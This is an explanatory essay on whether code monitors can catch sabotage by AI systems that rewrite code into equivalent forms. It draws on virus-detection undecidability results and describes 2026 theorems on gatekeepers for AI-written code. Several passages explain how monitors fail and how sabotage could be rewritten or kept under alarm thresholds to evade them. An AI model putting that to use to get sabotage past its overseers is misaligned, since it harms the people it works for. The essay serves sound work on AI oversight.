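# Can monitors catch sabotage when an AI can rewrite code into equivalent forms?

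## What a code monitor has to decide

A code monitor reads a program before it runs and decides whether to raise an alarm or block it. Monitors matter more as AI writes more software. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, though engineers still approve that code. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that figure and also cites a survey in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated, on average, that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025.

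People cannot read code as fast as AI systems write it. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if that gap persists, and already has Claude check proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they are merged. A retrospective analysis found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and missed the rest.

Those bugs were accidents, whereas sabotage is code or action by which an AI deliberately harms the people it works for while appearing to do the task. AI companies have monitors read the records of their internal agents partly because they fear sabotage, as GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* explains. An AI that can write code can write the same behaviour in countless ways, so a monitor that has learned to recognise one version of a harmful program may not recognise another.

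### Text and behaviour

A program's text is the characters in the file, including its names and structure. Its behaviour is what happens when a machine runs it: the answers it returns for each input, the files it changes, and the messages it sends.

A code monitor has the whole text in front of it, including parts that may run once a year or never, but it has to work out the behaviour. A run-time monitor, which watches what a program or agent does as it runs and can stop it, has the opposite advantage. It sees behaviour directly, but only the behaviour of the run in progress. Many harmful programs have a trigger, a condition that must hold before a hidden part of the program acts, and until the condition holds a run-time monitor has nothing to see. It may also have very little time once the hidden part starts. (*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a long survey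 of AI systems for programming, likewise puts validation before execution and oversight at run time under separate headings.)

How a monitor judges a program is a separate question from when it does so. Syntactic detection judges a program by features of its text, such as known byte patterns, names or structure. Antivirus signatures are one example. Behavioural detection judges a program by what it does or would do if run. A code monitor can therefore use behavioural detection before anyone relies on the program, for instance by reasoning about the code or running it in a sealed environment.

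Two programs are equivalent forms if their texts differ but they behave the same, as far as an observer can see, on every input. Equivalent forms are easy to make and numerous. Suppose a program has 30 places where the programmer could choose between two options without affecting the result, such as calling a counter i or k, or writing x + y or y + x. If the choices are independent, there are 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 possible texts. A computer that lists a million of them per second would finish in about 18 minutes, but with 60 such places it would need more than 36,000 years. A monitor that works from a list of known bad texts can therefore miss a bad program of ordinary length. Virus writers exploited this long before AI did, by writing metamorphic viruses, which rewrite their whole body into a new equivalent form when they copy themselves.

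The usual reply is normalisation, which means turning many equivalent forms into one standard form before inspecting it. Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, routinely do this to make programs run faster. *You can't fool the optimiser* (Godbolt, 2025) shows a compiler reducing four very different ways of writing x + y, including a loop and a function that calls itself, to the same single add instruction. The compiler translates each version into a simplified intermediate form, in which the loop becomes "increase y by x, then return y", so it doesn't need a list of odd ways to add numbers.

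### Summing the numbers from 1 to n

A harmless example shows how much the words "on every input" demand. Here are two ways to add up the whole numbers from 1 to n in the programming language C:

```
int sum_loop(int n) {
    int total = 0;
    for (int i = 1; i <= n; i++) total += i;
    return total;
}

int sum_formula(int n) {
    return n * (n + 1) / 2;
}
```

As mathematics the two are the same, and every school proof of the formula says so. But an int on most machines is a 32-bit signed number, whose largest value is 2,147,483,647. The formula multiplies before it halves, so its intermediate product is twice as large as the answer. At n = 46,340 the product is 2,147,441,940, which just fits. At n = 46,341 it is 2,147,534,622, which does not. On a machine where numbers that grow too large wrap round to the negative end of the range, the results are these:

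| n | Loop | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,050 | 5,050 |
| 46,340 | 1,073,720,970 | 1,073,720,970 |
| 46,341 | 1,073,767,311 | −1,073,716,337 |
| 65,535 | 2,147,450,880 | −32,768 |
| −5 | 0 | 10 |

The loop stays correct up to n = 65,535 because it never holds a value larger than the answer. For the 19,195 inputs from 46,341 to 65,535, the loop is right and the formula is wrong. They also differ on negative inputs, where the loop does nothing and returns 0, while the formula can return a nonzero number.

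A tester who tries 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 sees agreement, and so does one who tries every value up to 46,340. These tests establish agreement only on the inputs tested, but equivalence requires agreement on every possible input. A tester can check all 4.3 billion cases for a function with one 32-bit input. Two such inputs make about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs, which would take about 585 years to check at a billion per second.

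A program's source code does not determine its behaviour on its own. In C, for example, signed integer overflow is undefined, according to secure-coding rules from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. A compiler may therefore generate code that wraps the number round, stops the program, or assumes that overflow never happens. GCC has one option for wrapping and another for stopping, so the same file can give a negative total in one build and crash in the next. A code monitor that reads only the file cannot tell which will happen.

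The formula can be fixed. For multiplication, SEI recommends computing the product in a type with twice as many bits, then checking that the result fits. The compiler Clang does something similar automatically. In *When compilers surprise you* (2025), Godbolt gave it a summing loop, and it replaced the loop with a short run of arithmetic equivalent to the closed formula. Godbolt guesses that the odd order of the arithmetic is partly a way to avoid overflow. The multiplication also uses 64-bit registers, which leaves room for the product, and Clang first checks that the input is positive. Because the rewrite has to be right on every input, it handles edge cases as well as applying the schoolbook formula.

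### What a rewrite keeps

If program Q is an equivalent form of program P, it does the same thing as P on every input. A monitor whose verdict depends only on behaviour must therefore give P and Q the same verdict. For example, if P deletes a customer's records, so does Q, and such a monitor will flag both or neither. But a monitor that judges the code's text may flag P and pass Q, because the rewrite changed the text.

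The argument is short and, as far as it goes, I think unanswerable in its logic; the trouble lies in its premises.

Whether two programs are equivalent depends on what the observer can measure. A loop that adds the numbers from 1 to n performs n additions, while the formula n(n+1)/2 performs three operations, so an observer who times them can tell them apart. The difference hardly matters for a sum. But in a controller that must respond within a deadline, a late response may itself be the harm, and a rewrite judged equivalent without regard to timing could add or remove that harm. The comparison therefore has to include any behaviour that could cause the harm.

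The other premise is that the judge is perfect. A question is decidable if some procedure answers it correctly in finite time for every program. Whether a file contains the word "delete" is decidable. A property is confirmable if some procedure eventually confirms it in every program that has it and never in one that lacks it. Whether a program ever stops on a given input is confirmable, because we can run it and wait. If it stops, we have confirmed that it does, but if it is still running after a year, it might still stop later. Fred Cohen's 1984 proof about computer viruses showed that harm in general is not decidable, so real judges of behaviour are approximate, and an approximate judge can give different verdicts on equivalent programs. Compilers again provide a mild example. In *Why does Iterator::fold sometimes optimize to a closed-form formula*, a discussion on a Rust programming forum,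 one participant found that the compiler turned a hand-written summing loop into the formula when its condition was i < n, but not when it was i <= n.

### Rewrites that change something

Besides detecting harmful code in a new form, a monitor may need to detect a supposedly equivalent rewrite that quietly changes the code's behaviour. This requires comparing the rewrite with the original, whereas detecting harmful code requires judging only one program. Confirming that the two versions behave the same does not establish that the original was safe.

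Rewrites meant to preserve a program's behaviour often change it by accident. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, asked six language models to simplify or speed up short Python programs. The models could return a program unchanged if there was no safe rewrite. Dristi and Dwyer ran each original and its rewrite on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs and counted any difference in output as a failure. Of the 3,538 rewrites they could compare, 933 changed the program's behaviour. The failure rate ranged from about 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral. All six models are much weaker than those of late 2026, so these rates are poor evidence about current systems.

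The result about tests should stay valid for longer. Of the 933 faulty rewrites, 202 (about 22%) passed every test that came with the programs. More tests did not help. The collection with 21 tests per problem missed slightly more than the one with three. Dristi and Dwyer's method is also a test, though a much larger one, and it would pass the summation formula if all its inputs happened to fall between 0 and 46,340. It can establish that two programs differ, but a finding that they are equivalent remains provisional. *DIFUZZI* (2026) describes a public tool that automates this kind of comparison.

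### Intent

Suppose two programmers each replace the loop with the formula in a warehouse system. One has forgotten about overflow, while the other knows that the warehouse will soon pass 46,340 items and wants the totals to fail. They submit identical files. A monitor that receives only the file cannot distinguish the sabotage from the honest bug, however capable it is, because its input is the same in both cases.

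Programmers also write bugs of this kind by accident. In *Extra, Extra*, Bloch (2006) describes one in binary search, the standard method for finding an item in a sorted list. The program adds two positions and halves the sum to find the midpoint, and the sum overflows once the list has about a billion items. Jon Bentley had proved a version of the program correct and tested it in a well-known textbook, but the bug went unnoticed for two decades. Bloch's own version, in Java's standard library, had the bug for about nine years, and the faulty line would have looked the same if a saboteur had planted it.

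Context separates sabotage from honest mistakes. In 2003 someone slipped a line into a copy of the Linux source code that set a user's identity to zero, which is the all-powerful "root" account. A harmless check would have compared the identity with zero, and the two versions differ by one equals sign, a common typing error. InfoQ's *Linux Backdoor* (2013) points out that the change looked deliberate because the function had no reason to deal with user identities at all. The developers, however, noticed it because it lacked the link to an approved change that every other entry carried. Context can also suggest that a bug was not sabotage. Freedom to Tinker's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013) mentions a serious 2006 bug in Debian, a version of Linux. The blog had earlier examined whether the US National Security Agency planted that bug and concluded that it probably had not.

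A code monitor does better to look for harm and leave motive to an investigation with access to more than the code. The person whose records are at risk needs the line fixed whether or not the harm was deliberate, but motive matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to keep trusting the AI that wrote it.

### Missed cases and false alarms

A monitor can fail by passing harmful code or by raising a false alarm, an alarm on harmless code. How much each failure costs depends on how rare sabotage is. Suppose that 1 change in 10,000 is sabotage, and that a monitor catches 95% of sabotage and raises an alarm on 1% of harmless changes. Out of a million changes:

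- 100 are sabotage, of which the monitor catches 95 and misses 5;
- 999,900 are harmless, of which the monitor flags 9,999.

That makes 10,094 alarms, of which 95, or about one in 106, are correct. At ten minutes per alarm, reviewers need about 1,680 hours to find those 95 cases, and after a hundred false alarms they may not be reading very closely.

A better catch rate barely improves this. A monitor that caught all 100 cases would still be right only once in 101 alarms. The false-alarm rate matters much more. For half of all alarms to be right, it would have to fall from 1% to just under 0.01%. Rates that low may be within reach. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and none at the highest level, over tens of millions of recorded sessions. But a monitor can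 also raise few alarms because it misses sabotage, and the number of alarms can't show whether it does.

Suppose that rewriting sabotage into equivalent forms cuts the catch rate in the example from 95% to 50%, while the number of false alarms stays the same. Missed cases rise tenfold, from 5 to 50 per million changes. The total number of alarms falls by less than half a percent, from 10,094 to 10,049, and the people reading the alarms would have no reason to notice a drop this small.

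## Cohen's 1984 proof that no program detects every virus

That example assumes a monitor that makes mistakes, and a better monitor would make fewer. But in 1984 the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that every monitor makes some mistakes for at least one kind of unwanted program, viruses. The result is easy to overstate, so the steps of the proof matter.

### What counts as a virus

Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by altering them to include a copy of itself, possibly an "evolved" one. The definition requires only that the program spread, so a program that asks the user's permission, compresses files to save disk space and copies itself into them is a virus. Cohen points out that a compiler is also a virus when it compiles a new version of itself. A virus may also do damage, and may wait for a trigger such as a date before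 doing so.

Cohen had also built a virus. He thought of it on November 3, 1983, for a weekly seminar, and had it working after eight hours. He tested it with permission in five trials on a Unix machine, and each time it gave him full control in under an hour. The administrators then banned further security experiments.

Whether a program spreads is a fact about what it does, so spreading suits a proof better than harm, which depends on what somebody wanted. Most sabotage would never copy itself, but the argument doesn't rely on anything specific to copying. Every step below still holds if we replace "infect another program" with "delete the customer's records".

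### The proof

Suppose someone offers a detector D. It accepts the text of any program, always finishes, and returns "virus" if the program is a virus and "clean" if it is not. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, describes a program that runs D on itself and then does the opposite. Stripped down, it looks like this:

```
if D(this program's own text) = "virus" then
    stop
else
    infect another program
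```

If D returns "virus", the program stops without infecting anything, so it is not a virus and D is wrong. If D returns "clean", the program infects another program, so it is a virus and D is wrong. Since D could be any detector, no detector classifies every program correctly. This holds whether D searches for byte patterns, runs the program in a sealed machine for a week, or is a language model that reads the code, and no matter how fast the computer is.

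The self-reference is legitimate, even though the program has to contain its own text, including the part that contains that text. Stephen Kleene proved the theorem that allows this in 1938. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* explains that for any computable procedure that takes a program's text as input, some program carries out that procedure on its own text. Programs that print their own source code are a harmless example.

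The 1984 proof does have a small gap. In *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis*, Selçuk, Orhan and Batur credit Franz Steinparz with noticing in 1991 that Cohen's program runs D as part of itself. If D infects files whenever it runs, the program spreads whatever D returns, so "virus" is the right answer. The argument therefore rules out only detectors that are not viruses themselves. Cohen had already given a more formal proof in 1989, which avoids this gap by starting from the halting problem.

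### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that it is undecidable, using much the same argument. A program runs the supposed decider on its own code, then loops forever if the decider returns "stops" and stops if it returns "runs forever".

In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans shows that a perfect virus detector would solve the halting problem. Given any program P, Evans builds a second program that runs P and then infects a file if P finishes. To keep P from infecting anything itself, Evans redirects everything it writes to a temporary copy of the file system. The combined program is therefore a virus exactly when P stops. A perfect detector could thus determine whether P stops, which no procedure can do for every P.

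This version also shows that the impossible half of the detector's job is confirming that clean programs are clean. We can confirm that a program is a virus, just as we can confirm that one stops, because running it on more and more inputs for longer and longer will eventually reveal any infection. If we could also confirm that any clean program is clean, we could run both procedures side by side until one answered, and the question would be decidable after all. (Emil Post proved the general rule in 1944.) A code monitor that approves programs is therefore attempting something that no procedure can do for every program, even with unlimited time.

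### Whether two forms are equivalent

Cohen's companion result is the most relevant to rewriting. He noticed that a virus could change as it spread, and that even a short virus had a very large number of possible variants. An obvious defence is to keep one copy of the virus and test whether each new program is equivalent to it.

Cohen also proves that no procedure correctly decides equivalence for every pair of programs. Suppose D now takes two programs and returns "equivalent" or "different". Cohen constructs P1 and P2, two forms of one virus that differ in a single line. That line runs D(P1, P2) and, if the result is "equivalent", prints 1 in P1 and 0 in P2. The programs then behave differently, so D is wrong. If D returns "different", neither program prints anything, so they behave identically and D is wrong again.

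P1 and P2 both infect other programs, whatever D returns. Cohen notes that their viral effects are the same and only minor side effects may differ. A detector could therefore correctly flag both without determining whether they are equivalent. The theorem rules out a specific plan, which is to catch every rewrite by comparing it perfectly with a known original. It is a bigger problem for a monitor that has to check whether a supposedly faithful rewrite changed anything, because that monitor has to decide equivalence. Even so, many individual pairs are easy to check. For example, the compiler in Godbolt's demonstration had no trouble with four ways of adding two numbers.

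### Rice's theorem

Cohen's results are part of a larger group of related results. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, had already proved a theorem that covers nearly every question about what a program computes. Its modern form is as follows.

Every program has a number, and program i computes a function φᵢ, which may give no output for some inputs because the program runs forever on them. Let I be a set of programs such that if program j is in I and program k computes the same function, then k is also in I. If I is neither empty nor the set of all programs, then I is undecidable.

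The proof, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, turns a decider for I into a decider for a form of the halting problem:

1. Take a program b that never gives an output on any input. Assume b is outside I. (If it is inside, swap I with its complement and carry on.)
2. Since I is not empty, choose a program a inside it.
3. For any program x, build a new program that first runs x on x's own number and, if that ever finishes, does whatever a would do with the input.
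4. If x stops on its own number, the new program computes the same function as a, so it is in I. If x does not stop, the new program never gives an output, just like b, so it is outside I.

A decider for I would thus reveal which programs stop on their own number, and that question is undecidable.

The condition on I formally requires that the verdict depend only on a program's behaviour, so that equivalent forms get the same verdict. Suppose a monitor always returns a verdict, and flags some programs and passes others. The set of programs it flags is decidable, because the monitor decides it, so by Rice's theorem membership in that set cannot depend only on behaviour. There must therefore be two programs that compute the same function, one of which the monitor flags and the other of which it passes. Behavioural detection can make such pairs rarer or harder to find, but no improvement can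 remove them all. The theorem does not show how common these pairs are or whether any of them involves harm.

Rice proved that his own version of the result, which concerned the set of numbers a program can output, holds even if we accept only programs that are certain to finish. If a program always finishes, we can learn what it does on any one input by running it, but to learn that it never outputs 7 we might have to try every possible input. Rice also noted that the result has limits: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

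The theorem has another limit, which matters more for sabotage. It concerns the function a program computes, but harm may lie in what the program does along the way. Two payroll programs can return the same figure for every employee while one of them also sends the figures to a stranger. They compute the same function, so the theorem, read strictly, does not cover the sending. A version of the theorem applies if we count messages and file changes as part of the output. Alternatively, we can repeat Evans's construction with "send the figures" in place of "infect a file". Either way, no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever send the figures.

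Some questions about a program's actions are still decidable. For example, we can find out whether a program sends a message within its first million steps on a given input by running it for a million steps. Evans says in a footnote that Rice's theorem covers any non-trivial program behaviour, which is therefore a little too broad.

### A known virus that no detector identifies without error

Cohen also wrote that any particular virus can be detected by some particular scheme. His sample virus began with the line 1234567, so a program that looked for that line would catch it. This might suggest that the impossibility applies only to unknown viruses, and that a virus already captured for study can be reliably detected.

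In *An Undetectable Computer Virus*, Chess and White (2000) showed that this hope fails for some viruses if the detector must make no errors. They treat a virus as the largest set of programs in which every member eventually produces every other member, directly or through a chain of copies. Under their strict definition of detection, an algorithm A detects a virus V if, for every program p, A finishes on p and returns "true" exactly when p belongs to V.

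They also consider a looser notion, which allows a detector to confuse one virus with another. A must still finish on every program and return "true" for every member of V, and it must not return "true" for a program that belongs to no virus. It may give either answer for members of other viruses.

The virus W that defeats both kinds of detector contains a small test routine. Each member of W runs the routine on its own text, stops if the result is "true", and otherwise spreads, putting a randomly generated routine in the new copy. In the original member the routine always returns "false", so that member spreads. For any detector C, one of the possible copies has C as its test routine. If C returns "true" for that copy, the copy stops and belongs to no virus. If C returns anything else, the copy spreads and belongs to W. C is wrong about the copy in both cases. C also fails under the looser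 definition, because the program it wrongly flags is not a virus of any kind.

Cohen proved that every detector misjudges some program, but that program may differ from one detector to the next. Chess and White proved that there is a single virus that every detector misjudges, even after analysts have fully analyzed it.

Chess and White acknowledged that W poses little practical threat. Random routines are mostly junk, and if C were only 1,000 bytes long, fewer than one in 10²⁴⁰⁰ random strings of that length would match it. If somebody wrote the awkward copy by hand, no customer would mind a scanner flagging it, even though it stops without spreading, because it so closely resembles programs that do spread. Every widely used scanner of the time raised false alarms on an enormous number of possible files, and nobody cared because those files had never been on anyone's computer. On this view,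 users need a detector that catches all the working forms of a virus and falsely flags a vanishingly small number of the innocent programs that exist. Chess and White had no formal definition of such a detector and asked theorists for one.

### The price of reliability

Undecidability depends on programs that may run without limit. Selçuk and colleagues note that the standard problems of malware analysis become decidable when the malicious program's time or memory is bounded. The difficulty is then the amount of computation needed to solve them.

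Spinellis (2003), in *Reliable identification of bounded-length viruses is NP-complete*, studied the task that antivirus scanners actually face, which is finding a known virus of limited length in a known kind of machine. A problem is in the class NP if, given the right evidence, a quick check can verify any "yes" answer. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not" can be made true by some choice of values. A proposed choice is quick to check, but finding one that works may be slow because N variables allow 2ᴺ choices.

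Spinellis's reduction hides a satisfiability problem in a virus's family tree. Each copy of the virus consists of a copying function, a flag that starts as false, and a counter that starts at 0. When the virus copies itself, the function reads the counter in binary as a choice of values for the variables, tests the formula on that choice, and sets the flag to true if the formula comes out true. Once true, the flag stays true. Then the counter goes up by one. Spinellis works through the formula "(x₀ or x₁) and not x₀":

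| Copying step | x₀ | x₁ | Formula | Flag afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | false | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | false | false |
| 3 | false | true | true | true |
| 4 | true | true | false | true |

Suppose a detector must decide whether a program with the same copying function, a flag set to true and a counter at 4 is a descendant of the original. The program is a descendant if and only if some choice of values satisfies the formula. A detector that always decided such cases correctly and quickly could therefore be used to solve satisfiability, and every other problem in NP, quickly.

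So unless all those problems have fast solutions, any fully reliable detector for viruses of this kind must sometimes be slow. Trying every choice soon becomes as impractical as listing every equivalent text, because each extra variable doubles the work. Searching for one fixed pattern is much faster, taking no more steps than the combined lengths of the program and the pattern. Selçuk and colleagues cite a related proof by Jean-Marie Borello and Ludovic Mé that recognising one program as a metamorphic variant of another is also NP-complete.

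These results describe the worst case, and the problem may be manageable on the cases that occur in practice. Spinellis also offers a method that is fast even in the worst case. The detector flags every program that has the virus's copying function, whatever its flag and counter, which takes time proportional to the program's length. It wrongly flags some "descendants" that the original could never have produced, but users would probably tolerate that. Exact detection can be slow only because it must tell real descendants from impossible ones, a distinction that hardly any user needs.

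Spinellis was less optimistic about real metamorphic viruses, which had recently appeared. The fast detector works because every virus in the family shares a feature that legitimate programs lack. If a virus can change enough of itself, a detector broad enough to catch every form may also flag legitimate programs, and a narrower one may miss the virus.

### Whether detection is hopeless

Evans's reply is that an impossible problem calls for a different problem, not for surrender. Some of his arguments are better than others.

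The weakest, as Evans more or less concedes, is that real computers have finite memory. A finite machine that runs long enough must either stop or return to an earlier state and then repeat forever, so in principle the halting problem is decidable for it. But a machine with 16 kilobytes of memory has 2¹³¹⁰⁷² possible states, a number with 39,457 digits, so waiting for it to stop or repeat could take impractically long.

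A much better argument is that each proof needs only one program that the detector gets wrong, so Cohen's theorem is compatible with a detector that errs on one in a billion of the programs people actually write. Every detector that always answers must still err on infinitely many programs. If it erred on only 50, its makers could add a list of the 50 right answers and have a perfect detector, which the theorem rules out. But infinitely many errors can still be rare, just as infinitely many whole numbers are powers of ten but only ten of the first billion are.

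However, an error rate measured on ordinary code describes only how a monitor performs on code by ordinary authors. Cohen observed that any particular detection scheme can be evaded by some virus, and that an attacker who knows an alarm threshold can stay below it. If an AI were trying to get sabotage past a monitor, its programs would not be a random sample of ordinary code, so a low error rate on everyday changes would be weak evidence about them. The theorems do not show how much worse the rate would get, so that has to be measured by experiment.

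The proofs also assume that the detector must answer. Suppose it may return "doubtful" as well, and that the company runs nothing doubtful. Faced with Cohen's contradictory program, the detector returns "doubtful", the program stays on the shelf, and no contradiction arises, since the detector has made no false statement. An antivirus company could not refuse very freely, because its customers already owned the programs it scanned. A company whose AI writes new code is better placed, since it can send doubtful code back and require a plainer version. (Theorems published in November 2026 take up the checking of AI-written programs specifically.)

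A monitor that refuses any code it cannot clear will also block some harmless code. Cohen described a similar problem in controlling the flow of information between users. He argued that rules that err on the side of caution make a system less and less usable for sharing, until its users may end up isolated from one another. Whether such a monitor would become similarly restrictive depends on how much ordinary code it can clear, and we cannot learn that from an impossibility theorem.

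Finally, Evans suggests changing what a suspicious program can do. The shadow file system from his proof does this by making the program write only to a disposable copy, so it can't infect any permanent files. This would also break most useful programs, so a practical version would have to permit some changes and block others. Evans sees no theoretical reason why a system that watches and interrupts a program's behaviour could not be perfect.

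This seems to contradict Cohen, who argued that precise detection by behaviour is undecidable too. His example was the compiler, which spreads a copy of itself only when it receives certain inputs, so predicting the spread requires analysing the inputs first. But a run-time monitor doesn't need to predict anything, because it can wait until the program attempts the forbidden act and stop it then. The remaining difficulty, which Evans also ends with, is defining the forbidden act. A monitor that blocks every attempt to write to another program's file will prevent infection completely, but it will also prevent any compiler from working on that machine.

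## Theorems of November 2026 on checking programs written by AI

Two papers published in November 2026 prove theorems about the difference between predicting that AI-written code will do something forbidden and waiting for it to do so. Most of the underlying mathematics is decades old. The new results show which rules a code monitor can enforce, how much harmless code it has to refuse, and when a run-time monitor can do better.

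### A gatekeeper with unlimited time

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines an AI assistant that writes small programs and a gatekeeper that decides from the code whether each one may run. The gatekeeper knows the rule exactly, has the whole program, and can run it for as long as it likes before deciding.

Pérez-Acle considers three rules separately. Under the safety rule, a program must never perform a certain operation, which Pérez-Acle calls opening the safe. Under the confidentiality rule, it must publish the same sequence of values whichever of two secrets it receives. Under the response rule, it must eventually return an answer to every input.

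Every verdict needs a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a checking procedure can verify in finite time. If a program opens the safe at step 500, the number 500 is a certificate, because the checker can run the program for 500 steps and confirm that the safe opens. There is no limit on how long a certificate can be or how long it can take to find. Even so, a set can have certificates for all its programs and no others only if membership in the set is confirmable, because a procedure can try every possible certificate and eventually confirm each program that has one. Conversely, if some procedure confirms a property, the number of steps it needs for a given program can serve as that program's certificate.

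### What evidence can and cannot confirm

The gatekeeper might want to confirm that a program breaks or follows each of three rules. Of these six possibilities, the gatekeeper can confirm only that a program breaks the safety rule, by running the program and waiting for the safe to open.

It cannot confirm every safe program, for much the same reason that Evans's detector could not confirm every clean one. Suppose a program simulates some machine and opens the safe if the simulation stops. That program is safe exactly when the machine runs forever. Pérez-Acle takes this version of the argument from *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), which argues that strictly containing a superintelligent machine would require simulating a program that might include every other program.

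Confidentiality is harder to check because even a leak cannot always be confirmed. Suppose a program publishes a 0 with one secret, and with the other it simulates a machine and publishes a 0 only if the simulation stops. If the machine runs forever, the two reports differ and the program leaks. But an observer who has seen one report and is waiting for the other cannot tell whether it is late or will never come. Compliance cannot always be confirmed either, for the same reason as in the safety case, since a program that has leaked nothing so far may leak when its simulation ends. Pérez-Acle's observer sees only the published values, not the clock, and a different observer would change the classification.

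If a program waits for a simulated machine to stop before answering any input, it violates the response rule exactly when the machine runs forever, so violations are not confirmable. Compliance is not confirmable either. Pérez-Acle shows this with a program that, on input n, simulates the machine for n steps, answers if the machine is still running, and otherwise loops forever. This program answers every input, and so complies, exactly when the machine never stops.

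A more general theorem explains the pattern. For rules about visible behaviour, a category of programs is confirmable exactly when a finite record of events can establish membership, nothing the program does later can undo it, and a procedure can list the records that count. "Opened the safe" meets these conditions, unlike "never opens the safe". Every such rule puts the program that runs forever and does nothing visible on one side or the other, and that side is not confirmable, because a program that has been silent so far may still act.

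Pérez-Acle advises people who write rules to require something the program visibly does, such as publishing a signed attestation before it acts, which a gatekeeper can confirm. This doesn't establish that the program behaves well afterward, and most of the sabotage people fear would break a rule of the form "never do this".

### A program that waits for a counterexample

The simulated machine in these proofs can look like a trick, so Pérez-Acle also gives an example that a schoolchild could read:

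```
for n = 4, 6, 8, ...
    if n is not the sum of two primes then
        open the safe
```

Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. The program is harmless exactly when the conjecture is true, and the conjecture was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote. Nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so no test of reasonable length will catch the program doing anything wrong. Pérez-Acle ran it for up to a million steps, covering every even number up to 2,000,004, and a test that watched for the safe to open permitted it every time. The same test caught, at step 1,001, a control program that relied on the false conjecture that every square is below one million.

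A reviewer can fully understand the program in ten seconds and still not know whether it is safe, so the gatekeeper's difficulty here does not come from obscure code.

*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) studies a loop in which a statistical model proposes inputs that might break a program and a checker tries each one. Every break the checker confirms is real. But Kang and Kim prove that if the loop stops after some computable number of attempts and reports that no break exists, the report is wrong for infinitely many breakable programs, however good the model is. A better model finds breaks sooner, which could matter a great deal in practice, but its failure to find one doesn't prove that the program is safe. If a program breaks only on a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, a proof of the conjecture would certify the program, but a failed search for a counterexample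 would not.

### The safe program that every gatekeeper leaves out

A gatekeeper that never certifies an unsafe program must fail to certify infinitely many safe ones. Pérez-Acle shows how to write one such program. It searches for a certificate that the gatekeeper would accept for the program itself, and opens the safe if it finds one. If the gatekeeper ever certified this program, the search would succeed and the program would open the safe, which would make it unsafe. A gatekeeper that never certifies an unsafe program therefore never certifies this one, so the search never ends and the program is safe.

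This resembles Cohen's contradictory virus, except that the gatekeeper avoids the contradiction by not answering. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) point out in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* that people who trust a checker never to make a false claim can prove that a program of this kind behaves well, although the checker can never reach that verdict. The proof takes a few lines and uses that trust as a premise.

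If the gatekeeper's checking procedure takes n bits, the omitted program takes n bits plus a constant. Pérez-Acle built such a program for each of four simple certifiers of 64 to 409 characters, and each program needed 938 to 949 characters of extra code. None of the four certified the program built for it, and none of those programs opened the safe within 100,000 steps.

This program is also too long to resemble code seen in practice. If the gatekeeper is a language model that occupies hundreds of gigabytes, the program supplied by the proof is about as large, which is far larger than a routine change to a payroll system. The gatekeeper may well leave out smaller safe programs too, but the proof does not produce them.

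### Time limits

Real systems stop programs that run too long. A limit of T steps makes the safety question decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program for T steps.

Pérez-Acle's time-limit theorem shows that no checker can be right about every program and also run much faster than the time limit T. The proof uses a program that, like Cohen's, runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finishes while the program still has time to act, its answer is wrong, so a checker that is right about this program must run until too little time is left. The program can be short even when T is very large, because its text grows only with the number of digits in T.

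Pérez-Acle tried this on eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. One simulated the program for the entire limit and was right every time. The other seven were wrong every time, including one that simulated the program for half the limit, one that searched its text for the forbidden operation, and one that flipped a coin.

A code monitor that is faster than running the program must therefore sometimes make a mistake or decline to answer. Pérez-Acle also makes Evans's point about finite memory more precise by proving that, for machines with m bits of memory, an always-correct checker needs on the order of 2ᵐ steps for some program of about m bits.

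### Lists that admit enough

The gatekeeper must admit harmless programs that someone needs and refuse programs that break the rule. It may admit or refuse harmless programs that nobody needs. Pérez-Acle calls a set of programs a separator if it contains every program that the gatekeeper must admit and none that it must refuse.

A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can meet both requirements exactly when a decidable separator exists. If the gatekeeper is allowed never to reach a verdict on some programs, a confirmable separator is enough. These results hold because the programs that a successful gatekeeper admits form a separator, and any procedure for a separator can be used as a gatekeeper. However, if the gatekeeper must admit every safe program, no separator exists.

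Linux uses an allowlist for eBPF programs, which are small extensions that run inside the core of the operating system. Its verifier admits only those it can prove safe. Another kind of allowlist admits programs that arrive with a proof from their author. Allowlists also refuse some harmless code. Pérez-Acle measured how much on every possible machine with three, four and five states, using very crude allowlists. One that admitted only machines with no forbidden operation anywhere never admitted a bad machine, but the share of safe machines it admitted fell from 71.9% at three states to 47.3% at five. For confidentiality, the share fell from 35.3% to 10.9%.

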